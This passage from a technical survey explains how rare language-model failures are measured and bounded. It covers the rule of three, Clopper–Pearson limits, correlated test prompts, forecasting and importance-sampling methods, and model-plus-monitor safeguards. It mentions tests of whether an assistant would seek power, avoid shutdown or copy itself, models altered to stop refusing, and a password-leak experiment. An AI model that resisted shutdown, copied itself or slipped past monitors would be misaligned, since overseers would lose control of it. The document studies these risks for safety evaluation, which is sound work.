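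The model acting as judge in *FUSE* scored dangerous answers more accurately than harmless ones. Three experts rated 50 answers without seeing the judge's scores, which were on average 18 points higher than theirs. The typical gap was about 32 points on answers that most of the experts considered safe and about 2 points on those they considered unsafe. The judge's scores therefore greatly understate the difference between harmless and dangerous answers, so Jin and colleagues use them only to rank models.

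Human raters similarly tend to avoid the ends of a scale, according to research that Krisper cites, and one of the three *FUSE* experts never gave the top mark in any of the four harm categories. Rules meant to prevent false alarms can also keep scores away from the top of the scale. Wu and colleagues consider severity ratings inherently noisy, so they count a harm as severe only if all three physicians call it severe. If two say severe and one says moderate, the weight drops from 24 to 8. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) likewise gives a harmful answer more weight when the judges agree about it. Both rules make scores more reliable, but judges probably agree least about unfamiliar and extreme failures.

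False alarms are a serious problem when the severity scale has no upper limit. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless task in a million as a $10 billion catastrophe, that error alone adds $10,000 per task to the estimate for version B, whose true expected harm is $0.53. On the scale of 1, 3 and 5 points, the same error raises B's score by only about 5%. A limit reduces the effect of the judge's worst mistakes on the average, but it also gives real catastrophes less weight. With an unlimited scale, people would have to check every top rating by hand, which is practical as long as there are few of them.

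### Harmful text and harm in the world

A dangerous answer causes harm only if someone chooses to act on it, has the skill and materials to do so, and gets past any other safeguards. Most severity scores leave out these conditions, so they measure potential harm. To convert a score to sₖ, an assessor needs the probability that the failure leads to harm and the size of that harm in a real unit.

Medical studies give some idea of how far potential harm can exceed actual harm. Wu and colleagues found that the advice of individual AI systems could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases if a doctor followed it as though it were complete. They say that these figures are not rates of real clinical events. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, some of which a doctor would presumably notice. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, those with AI help often left out good recommendations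 that the AI had made, so doctors don't simply copy what they are given.

A severity score for bad advice is a poor measure of net harm unless the assessor also knows what the patient would have got without it. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than following the advice of any of the systems.

For agents, testers can score actions instead of words. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) rates computer-operating agents from 0 to 100 according to what they did in the test, which removes the doubt about whether anyone would follow a model's written instructions. The judge is supposed to consider how far the damage spreads and whether it is reversible, but the top score requires only that the harmful behaviour be complete and unambiguous. An agent that plainly deletes one user's files might score as high as one that wipes a hospital's database. The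 test also can't measure how much the loss would have harmed a real owner.

People tend to check a model's work less when a new version is more reliable, and severity scores also leave this out. Two versions could therefore get the same score even though the newer one does more harm per failure.

### What bounded scales are good for

Bounded scales remain popular because raters can apply them consistently, one extreme rating can't decide the result, and nobody has to choose a dollar value for a death. Wheatley and colleagues needed such a value to measure all nuclear accidents in one unit. They used $6 million per death, the low end of the figures that US agencies use, and acknowledged that the practice is controversial.

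These scales work well for deciding which failures to fix first. *CART* (2026), a system for automated red-teaming, rates each failure from 1 to 5 on severity, how widely the damage would spread, and how reliably the failure recurs. It combines these ratings with the judge's confidence into a score that puts the failure in one of four priority classes. An engineer with fifty bugs needs a sensible order to work through them, and it hardly matters whether the first is ten or a thousand times as bad as the second. Bounded scales also work well for comparing models on common failures of similar severity, such as poor medical advice in routine consultations.

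Average severity scores are unsuitable for deciding whether expected harm has risen between versions when catastrophic failures could make up much of the total. Testers can instead keep the severity levels, assign each a range of real amounts of harm with no upper limit for the top level, and report the number of failures at every level. The size of top-level failures then needs its own estimate, which may have to come from past disasters or surveys of experts. Tests will usually find no failures at that level, so the estimate of expected harm depends on how high their true rate could be without any appearing in the tests.

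## How many tests does it take to bound a rare failure rate?

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, testers need about three million tests without a failure. This follows from the statistical rule of three, under which n tests without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

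(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters for AI tests too, because if a judge detects only half of a model's failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

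Kaur applied the rule to public safety benchmarks. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a harm rate as high as one in 174. The largest set in that review has 2,100 prompts, and a model that gives no harmful answers to those could still have a rate as high as one in 701. Angell and colleagues used 313 requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand prompts would have a 73% chance of answering each of those requests once without a failure.

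### When some tests fail

The usual method for small numbers of failures is one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of n tests fail, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is 5%:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. With k = 0, this is the equation behind the rule of three. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between its ends. Its upper end is the p at which k or fewer failures have a 2.5% chance. Its lower end is the p at which k or more failures have a 2.5% chance, or zero if there were no failures.

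| Failures in a million tests | 95% upper limit, per million | Two-sided 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

After one failure, the true rate could plausibly be nearly five times the observed rate, but after ten it could plausibly be only up to 1.7 times the observed rate. The common shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, is useless when no test fails because it gives a range from zero to zero.

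### A million tests of version B

In the running example, version B causes a $10 billion catastrophe once in 20 billion tasks, which adds $0.50 per task to its expected harm. After a million tests without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate would be three in a million. At $10 billion per catastrophe, that limit allows $30,000 of expected harm per task, 60,000 times the true figure. Version A would get the same limit, although its catastrophes are fifty times rarer.

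The $30,000 is an upper bound on the harm, not an estimate of it. Treating a bound as an estimate also causes trouble in medicine. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that people report only after a drug is on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is.

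If each failure costs s dollars and the acceptable expected harm is h dollars per task, the failure rate has to be below h/s, so the number of clean tests needed is

n ≈ 3s / h

Bounding the expected harm from catastrophes at $0.10 per task would therefore take 300 billion clean tests, which would cost $3 billion at a cent per test. The same bound would take 3 million clean tests for serious failures, which cost $100,000 each, and 3,000 for minor ones, which cost $100 each.

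A model can also fail the test even if it is safe enough. A's catastrophes add only $0.01 per task to expected harm, a tenth of the limit, but A would have about a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe in 300 billion tests. B would have about 15 catastrophes in the same number of tests.

The number of tests also has to exceed the amount of use. After n tests with no failures, the upper limit on the expected number of failures in the next N tasks is 3N/n. Lowering that limit to one catastrophe in a deployment of 10 billion tasks would take 30 billion tests with no failures. B's catastrophes are also 100,000 times rarer than the rarest failures that OpenAI can measure by replaying old conversations. Some methods need fewer samples, but Angell and colleagues report a reduction of only 10 to 20 times, which would still leave at least 15 billion tests.

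### What to believe after a clean set of tests

The rule of three doesn't give the probability that the failure rate is below 3/n. To calculate that, an assessor needs a prior, which is a set of beliefs about the rate before the tests, and then updates it with Bayes' theorem. One common family of priors, the beta distributions, has two parameters, a and b, and after n clean tests the mean failure rate is

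a / (a + b + n)

The beta prior works as though the assessor had already seen *a* failures and *b* passes. If *a* and *b* are both 1, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing. The 95% limit after *n* clean tests is then almost exactly 3/*n*, so the two approaches agree. Other priors can give very different answers, as in these four assessments of catastrophic failures after the same million clean tests. The second and fourth priors are not beta distributions.

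| Belief before the tests | Mean rate afterwards | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 10⁻⁶ | $10,000 |
| Every tenfold range from 10⁻¹² to 1 is equally likely | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | about $760 |
| Very low rate, as if from 20 billion earlier tests (a = 1, b = 2 × 10¹⁰) | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | $0.50 |
| 50% chance that the failure is impossible, otherwise every rate is equally likely | 10⁻¹² | $0.01 |

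The answers differ by a factor of a million. The third assessor gets the right figure for version B only by starting with it, since the tests lower that estimate by just 0.005%. The fourth prior is a poor choice, though it may look modest. Under it, the failure is probably common if it is possible at all. A million clean tests rule out a common failure, so almost all the remaining probability falls on the failure being impossible.

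Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about software that controls aircraft and industrial plants. They showed that if software has run for t₀ hours without failing and the assessor had no earlier knowledge of it, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). Testers would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing to show that it has an even chance of running for another billion. An assessor who needs an even chance of a million hours but tests for only a thousand must more or less believe before testing that the software is that reliable.

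Such a belief could come from a developer's record, but Littlewood and Strigini found that even a perfect record doesn't help much either. If all of a developer's first n products met their target, and the assessor had no earlier view of the developer's methods, the probability that the next product meets its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still an 8% chance that the next product falls short, even if it is comparable with the others.

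### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

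Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days. Chat models are closer to this exception than flight software is. At one test per second, 10,000 copies of a model could run 300 billion tests in just under a year. It would be harder to pay for the tests and to find 300 billion tasks that differ enough to be worth running.

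Testing two safeguards separately and multiplying their failure rates takes far fewer tests, but the product can be too low if the safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose version B passes a million tests, and so does a monitor meant to block catastrophic actions. Each then has an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on its failure rate. The product is 9 × 10⁻¹², or $0.09 of expected harm per task, which would meet the $0.10 limit with two million tests instead of 300 billion.

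The multiplication is valid only if the model and the monitor fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. The same could happen with a model and a monitor, particularly if they were trained on similar data.

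If testers can't assume that the model and the monitor fail independently, they can add the two sets of tests but can't multiply the two limits. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives a bound for this case. With two million clean tests in total, it limits the joint failure rate to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, or expected harm to $15,000 per task. The best remedy is to measure how often the monitor misses the model's own failures, because that rate can be multiplied by the model's failure rate without assuming independence. But when the failures are very rare, testers may have none to test the monitor on.

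The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

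Other versions of the question require even more testing. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, of driving, because testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, and if they were 5% safer, 215 billion miles. By the same calculation, testers would need about 2 trillion tests to estimate B's catastrophic failure rate to within 20%.

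Kalra and Paddock found that less severe outcomes take less testing. The same fleet could show that its rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months. Road tests can therefore give useful evidence about injuries long before they do about deaths. Similarly, a million tests would give a good estimate of B's rate of minor failures but a very poor estimate of its rate of catastrophes.

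Regulators have had to work within these limits. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidelines that set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that software had met one. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry instead barred a plant's safety case from assuming that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the test results were. The plant therefore needed separate protection. The British approach seems the better model for AI agents, because it makes the people deploying a system plan for failures they can't rule out.

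### Repeated and similar prompts

All these calculations assume independent tests. A benchmark that asks the same question in a hundred slightly different ways doesn't provide a hundred independent tests, because a model that passes one variant will probably pass the others. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tests in each group of similar tests. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if all results within a group are always the same.

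*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, contains groups of about 45 questions, with each group generated from one rule. The correlation within groups was about 0.9, so the roughly 5,000 questions gave about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error for a model that answers 75% correctly from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared two ways of choosing 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 when they were ten variants of each of ten templates.

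Asking exactly the same question again helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and on one benchmark those ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. As the number of repeats grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeated ratings. Even for the model with the least correlated ratings on that benchmark, unlimited repeats would be equivalent to about two independent ratings.

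Suppose the million tests of version B consist of 10,000 templates with 100 variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.9. The effective sample size is about 11,100, and the upper limit on expected harm from catastrophes rises from $30,000 per task to about $2.7 million. The tester can't measure this correlation from tests with no failures, because every result is the same. The tester has to estimate it from more common failures, which may cluster differently. A cautious tester could count each template as a single test.

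Repeated samples show how often one particular prompt leads to a failure. But Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. Ten thousand safe answers to one prompt are therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when another user words it differently.

Developers' published results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports in which models had zero or near-zero success at tasks that testers hoped they would fail. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the rule of three. If a report gives a rate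 of 0% without the number of tests, readers can't calculate an upper limit on the true rate from it.

### Recipe cards

When failures are fairly common, a developer can base decisions on the upper limit without running an unreasonable number of tests. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, propose this for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. A company may run the same training procedure on each customer's data, and each combination of procedure and data is a separate recipe. Runs of the same recipe still differ because the random seed changes, and some produce a model that barely works. Choi and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models and found none that reported how often this happens.

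Their "recipe card" lists how many training runs the developer made, how many fell below a required score, and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate. The claim counts as "established" only if that limit is within a tolerance chosen in advance. If no run fails, this takes at least 22 runs for a 10% tolerance at 90% confidence, 59 for 5% at 95%, and 459 for 1% at 99%.

Choi and colleagues tested the rule on 36 recipes for training models to detect made-up answers, running each recipe 59 times. A run failed if its model scored below 0.70, and the tolerance was 10%.

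| Approve a recipe if | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Approvals followed by too many failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 48% |
| Observed failure rate is at most 10% | 19 | 12 | 8.9% |
| Upper limit on failure rate is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0.6% |

For the last column, the researchers repeatedly split each recipe's runs in two, applied the rule to one half, and checked whether more than 10% of the other half failed. The mean did badly because a recipe can have a high average and still collapse occasionally. One recipe had a mean score of 0.88, well above the required 0.70, but 12 of its 59 runs failed. The observed failure rate did much better with many runs, but it approved 19 recipes after only five runs each, when even five runs without a failure leave an upper limit of 37% on the failure rate.

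The stricter rule also rejects some good recipes. A recipe with a true failure rate of 5% has only a 43% chance of approval after 59 runs and would need 128 runs for an 80% chance. A developer can't keep adding runs until the recipe passes, because each extra check is another chance to approve a bad recipe by luck. An approval also may not hold for other kinds of data. The training procedure behind one recipe had no failures in 59 runs on question-answering data but failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data.

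Recipe cards count every failure equally, so a developer would need a separate tolerance for each level of severity. For version B's catastrophes, a limit of $0.10 per task means a tolerance of one catastrophe in 100 billion tasks. After any practical number of tests, the verdict for both versions A and B would be "not established".

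## Can the risk of failures that testing never produced be forecast?

Testers can forecast the risk of some failures that never occurred in testing, but they have to define the failure in advance and use test queries that resemble the ones the model will receive in use. The rule of three uses only one fact about each test, whether the model failed. But a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, so testers can also work out how likely it was to fail. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer from one model and a one in 10 billion chance from another. Both models will probably give 1,000 safe answers, so testers couldn't tell them apart by counting failures.

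Researchers use this extra information in two main ways. Extrapolation measures how close the model comes to failing on a small set of queries and extends the pattern to a larger set. Importance sampling alters the model so that it fails often, counts the failures, and corrects for the alteration.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) started this line of work by comparing the two approaches on tiny models with one to four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs to estimate them. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling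 did best. The task was artificial, because the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens and the "failure" was a single token that a developer could block.

### Extending a straight line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, moved extrapolation to realistic queries and full-sized models. They start from the query risk r of each test query, which they call its elicitation probability, and convert it to a score:

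ψ = −ln(−ln r)

The score rises with the risk and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ, known as the survival function. Among 1,000 test queries, S is about 1/1,000 at the highest score and about 1/100 at the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S = aψ + b

The riskiest of n queries should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast score Q(n), which converts back to a query risk:

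Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

r = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

(Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with a minus sign before b, but the plus sign is what follows from the line.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to predict floods. The highest values in a large sample tend to follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, ln S is nearly a straight line for the highest values. Jones and colleagues have theoretical reasons to expect this pattern here, but it is an assumption for any particular model and set of queries.

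Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the tenth riskiest has a one in a million chance, and the scores between them lie on a straight line. Then a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so Q is about −1.41 and r is about 0.017, or one in 60.

| Number of queries | Risk of the riskiest query | Source |
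|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the testers took one answer to each of their 1,000 queries, they would have a better than 99.9% chance of seeing nothing harmful. But if users send 100,000 queries and get one answer to each, the same line implies about a one in eight chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk. It is more useful for estimating expected harm than the risk of the single worst query, because it depends on the failure rate, which is about 1.3 in a million in this example.

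### How accurate were the forecasts?

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

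The remaining forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a developer feel safe without good reason.

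For aggregate risk, the line's forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. An error in the failure rate changes expected harm by the same factor. If a tester forecast the rate of version B's catastrophes this accurately, the estimate of expected harm might fall anywhere between $0.025 and $10 per task, when the true figure is $0.50. That would still be far more informative than the $30,000 upper limit from a million clean tests, but nobody has shown that the method is this accurate for catastrophes.

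In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues also approximated a query's risk by the probability that the model would produce exactly one chosen sentence containing the dangerous information. Calculating this probability takes a single run of the model, but the result excludes every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but sampling can't measure risks too small to show up in a few hundred answers.

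The forecasts also worked reasonably well on multiple-choice questions about whether an AI assistant would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Here the researchers varied the assistant's instructions instead of the user's queries. When none of the tested instructions had made the bad option more likely than the alternative, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may be weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

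None of these forecasts extrapolated to more than about a thousand times the number of queries in the test set. Forecasting for version B's 10 billion tasks from a million tests would mean extrapolating to ten thousand times the number tested. The forecasts also all assumed that the test queries and the later queries came from the same source.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Extrapolation needs query risks, and those are expensive to measure when they are small. Angell and colleagues measure them with importance sampling. To get a model that fails more often, they add a fixed adjustment, calculated from examples of safe and unsafe answers, to the original model's internal activations. They take k answers from the altered model and estimate the original model's query risk as

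r̂ = (1/k) × Σᵢ [P(xᵢ) / A(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives answer xᵢ, A(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance gets a weight of 1/1,000. This weight offsets the higher frequency, so the estimate is right on average, provided that the altered model can give every harmful answer that the original can.

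For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each of those 50 is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with those from sampling the original model 10,000 times per query. Importance sampling generally matched these results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and it saved the most samples where bad answers were rarest.

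The savings are valuable because single answers provide so little information. The table shows, for each of the five models, the share of the 313 harmful requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | With one answer per request | At least once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
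| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each gives one answer per request, but not when each gives 10,000. A comparison of two model versions could also miss a difference in safety if it used only one answer per request.

Because the estimates needed less computation, the researchers could also measure how much the wording of a request affects the risk. Phi-4's estimated risk was five in a trillion on one request about belittling people because of their gender and 1.5 in 1,000 on a reworded version, a 300-million-fold difference. However, nobody could check the lower figure by sampling the original model directly.

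Importance sampling can estimate the query risks needed for a forecast. If F(t) is the fraction of queries with a risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the highest risks among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because they split the requests at random and different wordings of the same request probably ended up in both groups.

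### When the altered model fails differently

An altered model is useful only if it fails in the same ways as the original. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a model calls a user a numbskull once in a million answers and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the altered version says "numbskull" constantly and "buffoon" almost never. A tester who studies the altered version will estimate that about one answer in a million contains an insult, when the true rate is eleven times higher. Importance sampling corrects for this in principle, because a rare "buffoon" would get an enormous weight, but a few hundred samples may not contain one.

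Long answers make the problem worse. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that an answer's weight is the product of one ratio for each token, so small differences between the models multiply. If the original model is 1% more likely than the altered one to choose each token, a 1,000-token answer has a weight of about 21,000 and can dominate the whole estimate. An agent that works for hours produces far more than 1,000 tokens.

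Yang and colleagues also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure before they can build the altered model. Examples of rude or dangerous answers are easy to find, but finding one of a failure that nobody has observed may take most of the effort. Yang and colleagues avoid needing examples by training the altered model to move toward the failure, using a signal that gives partial credit for coming closer. They estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But the models were small, and the events were simple ones with known probabilities, such as whether certain tokens appear. The typical size of the larger errors was still 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

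Pernice and Aranguri blend the token probabilities of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a version that has lost its tendency to refuse. They measure how often different blends fail, then extend a straight line through those rates, on a logarithmic scale, to estimate the original model's rate. If a blend fails 10% of the time, and two further equal steps toward the original bring the rate down to 1% and 0.1%, then the original, another two steps away, should fail about 0.001% of the time. The method was as good as ordinary sampling at identifying which harmful requests the model would ever comply with, using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling. However, the straight line is only an observed pattern, and it could fail to hold for other models.

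Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, apply a similar idea to comparing versions, asking whether extra training made a rare failure rarer. In one example, they trained Qwen3-8B to write a more secure check of secret codes. Neither the original nor the retrained model would typically fail in 2,000 attempts, so an ordinary test can't show whether the training helped. The researchers measure how the training changed the model's token probabilities, push the model in the opposite direction until failures are common, and extend the trend back to both versions.

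Of 41 estimates checked against direct measurements, 37 were within a factor of three. The method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000 from about 1,000 answers labeled by a judge, while measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of answers. Importance sampling was more accurate than extending the trend when the failures took a single form, such as one insecure line of code, but it sometimes missed badly when they took several forms. This is good evidence that the problem with the numbskull and the buffoon occurs in practice. The method also needs the full token probabilities of two closely related models, so it suits a developer checking its own retraining better than a customer comparing two products.

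Some failures are almost impossible to produce on purpose. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that looks random. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular hash, so importance sampling would find nothing, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues for methods like this, which would estimate the probability of a catastrophe without having to find an input that causes one.

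So far these methods have mostly worked on tiny models, and they can err in either direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest outputs. A method that models the network's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. When a failure could cost billions, an estimate of zero is probably the worse mistake, since it removes the failure from the expected harm.

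### Inputs that the test set lacks

The most serious criticism of straight-line forecasts comes from Schwarzer and Niekum, who tested them on real chatbot prompts labeled as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050.

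They trace the errors to separate causes. For the highest score in deployment,

forecast − actual score = T + C − G + remainder

T is noise from random sampling. The top score in a test of 1,000 queries might be a one in 500 or a one in 5,000 score, but the method always treats it as about one in 1,000. With ten scores, this tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that their forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale.

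C comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if the highest scores rise more slowly than the line as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. G is never negative and appears when deployment contains a risky kind of input that the test set lacked, so it can only lower the forecast. The remainder is small for some score distributions but can be about as large as T for others.

The invented test of 1,000 queries shows how large G can be. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that has a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer. The test has a 95% chance of containing no such query. If it contains none, the line doesn't change, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is still one in 60. But 100,000 real queries would contain about five that use the trick, raising the chance of at least one harmful answer from one in eight to about 93%.

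As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, nobody can forecast scores on rare inputs from scores on common ones if the common scores carry little information about the rare ones. A better way of fitting the line would not help. A larger test set helps only if it is large enough to include the trick. People who misuse models also look for new tricks after release, so even a perfectly representative sample of last month's queries could lack the most dangerous kind of query that appears next month.

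### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large set that represents deployment. They make the forecast from the small set, measure its error on the large one, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, raising the model's risk on ordinary inputs would bring the forecast closer to the truth. This happened in an experiment where a language model had to keep a password secret. Without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore used only adjustments that would lower the risk score of the input concerned.

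With that safeguard, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and 14 in a second experiment, in which a simple agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. This means the typical error shrank by factors of about eight and four, respectively. The highest risks also fell.

In the password experiment, ordinary safety training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. In the grid experiment, training the agent to do its job better reduced it by a factor of 15, about the same as the new method. When the researchers also corrected the grid forecasts for their average bias, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for training the agent to do its job better.

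A variant of the training meant to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic user prompts and 4.4 in the password experiment. These factors are probably a better guide to what a developer could expect from real prompts than the factor of 60, which came from a game with a built-in rare attack. When the researchers first tried their main method on the toxic prompts, the models stopped giving normal replies.

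This method could help a developer make known attacks predictable, but it gives little reason to trust forecasts about attacks that nobody has thought of. The training inputs have to include the rare, risky kind, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on new examples of the kinds of input used in training. Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful, because the model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, in the part the score doesn't cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies and found no leaks from the trained model, compared with 388 from the original.

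### Agents and reasoning models

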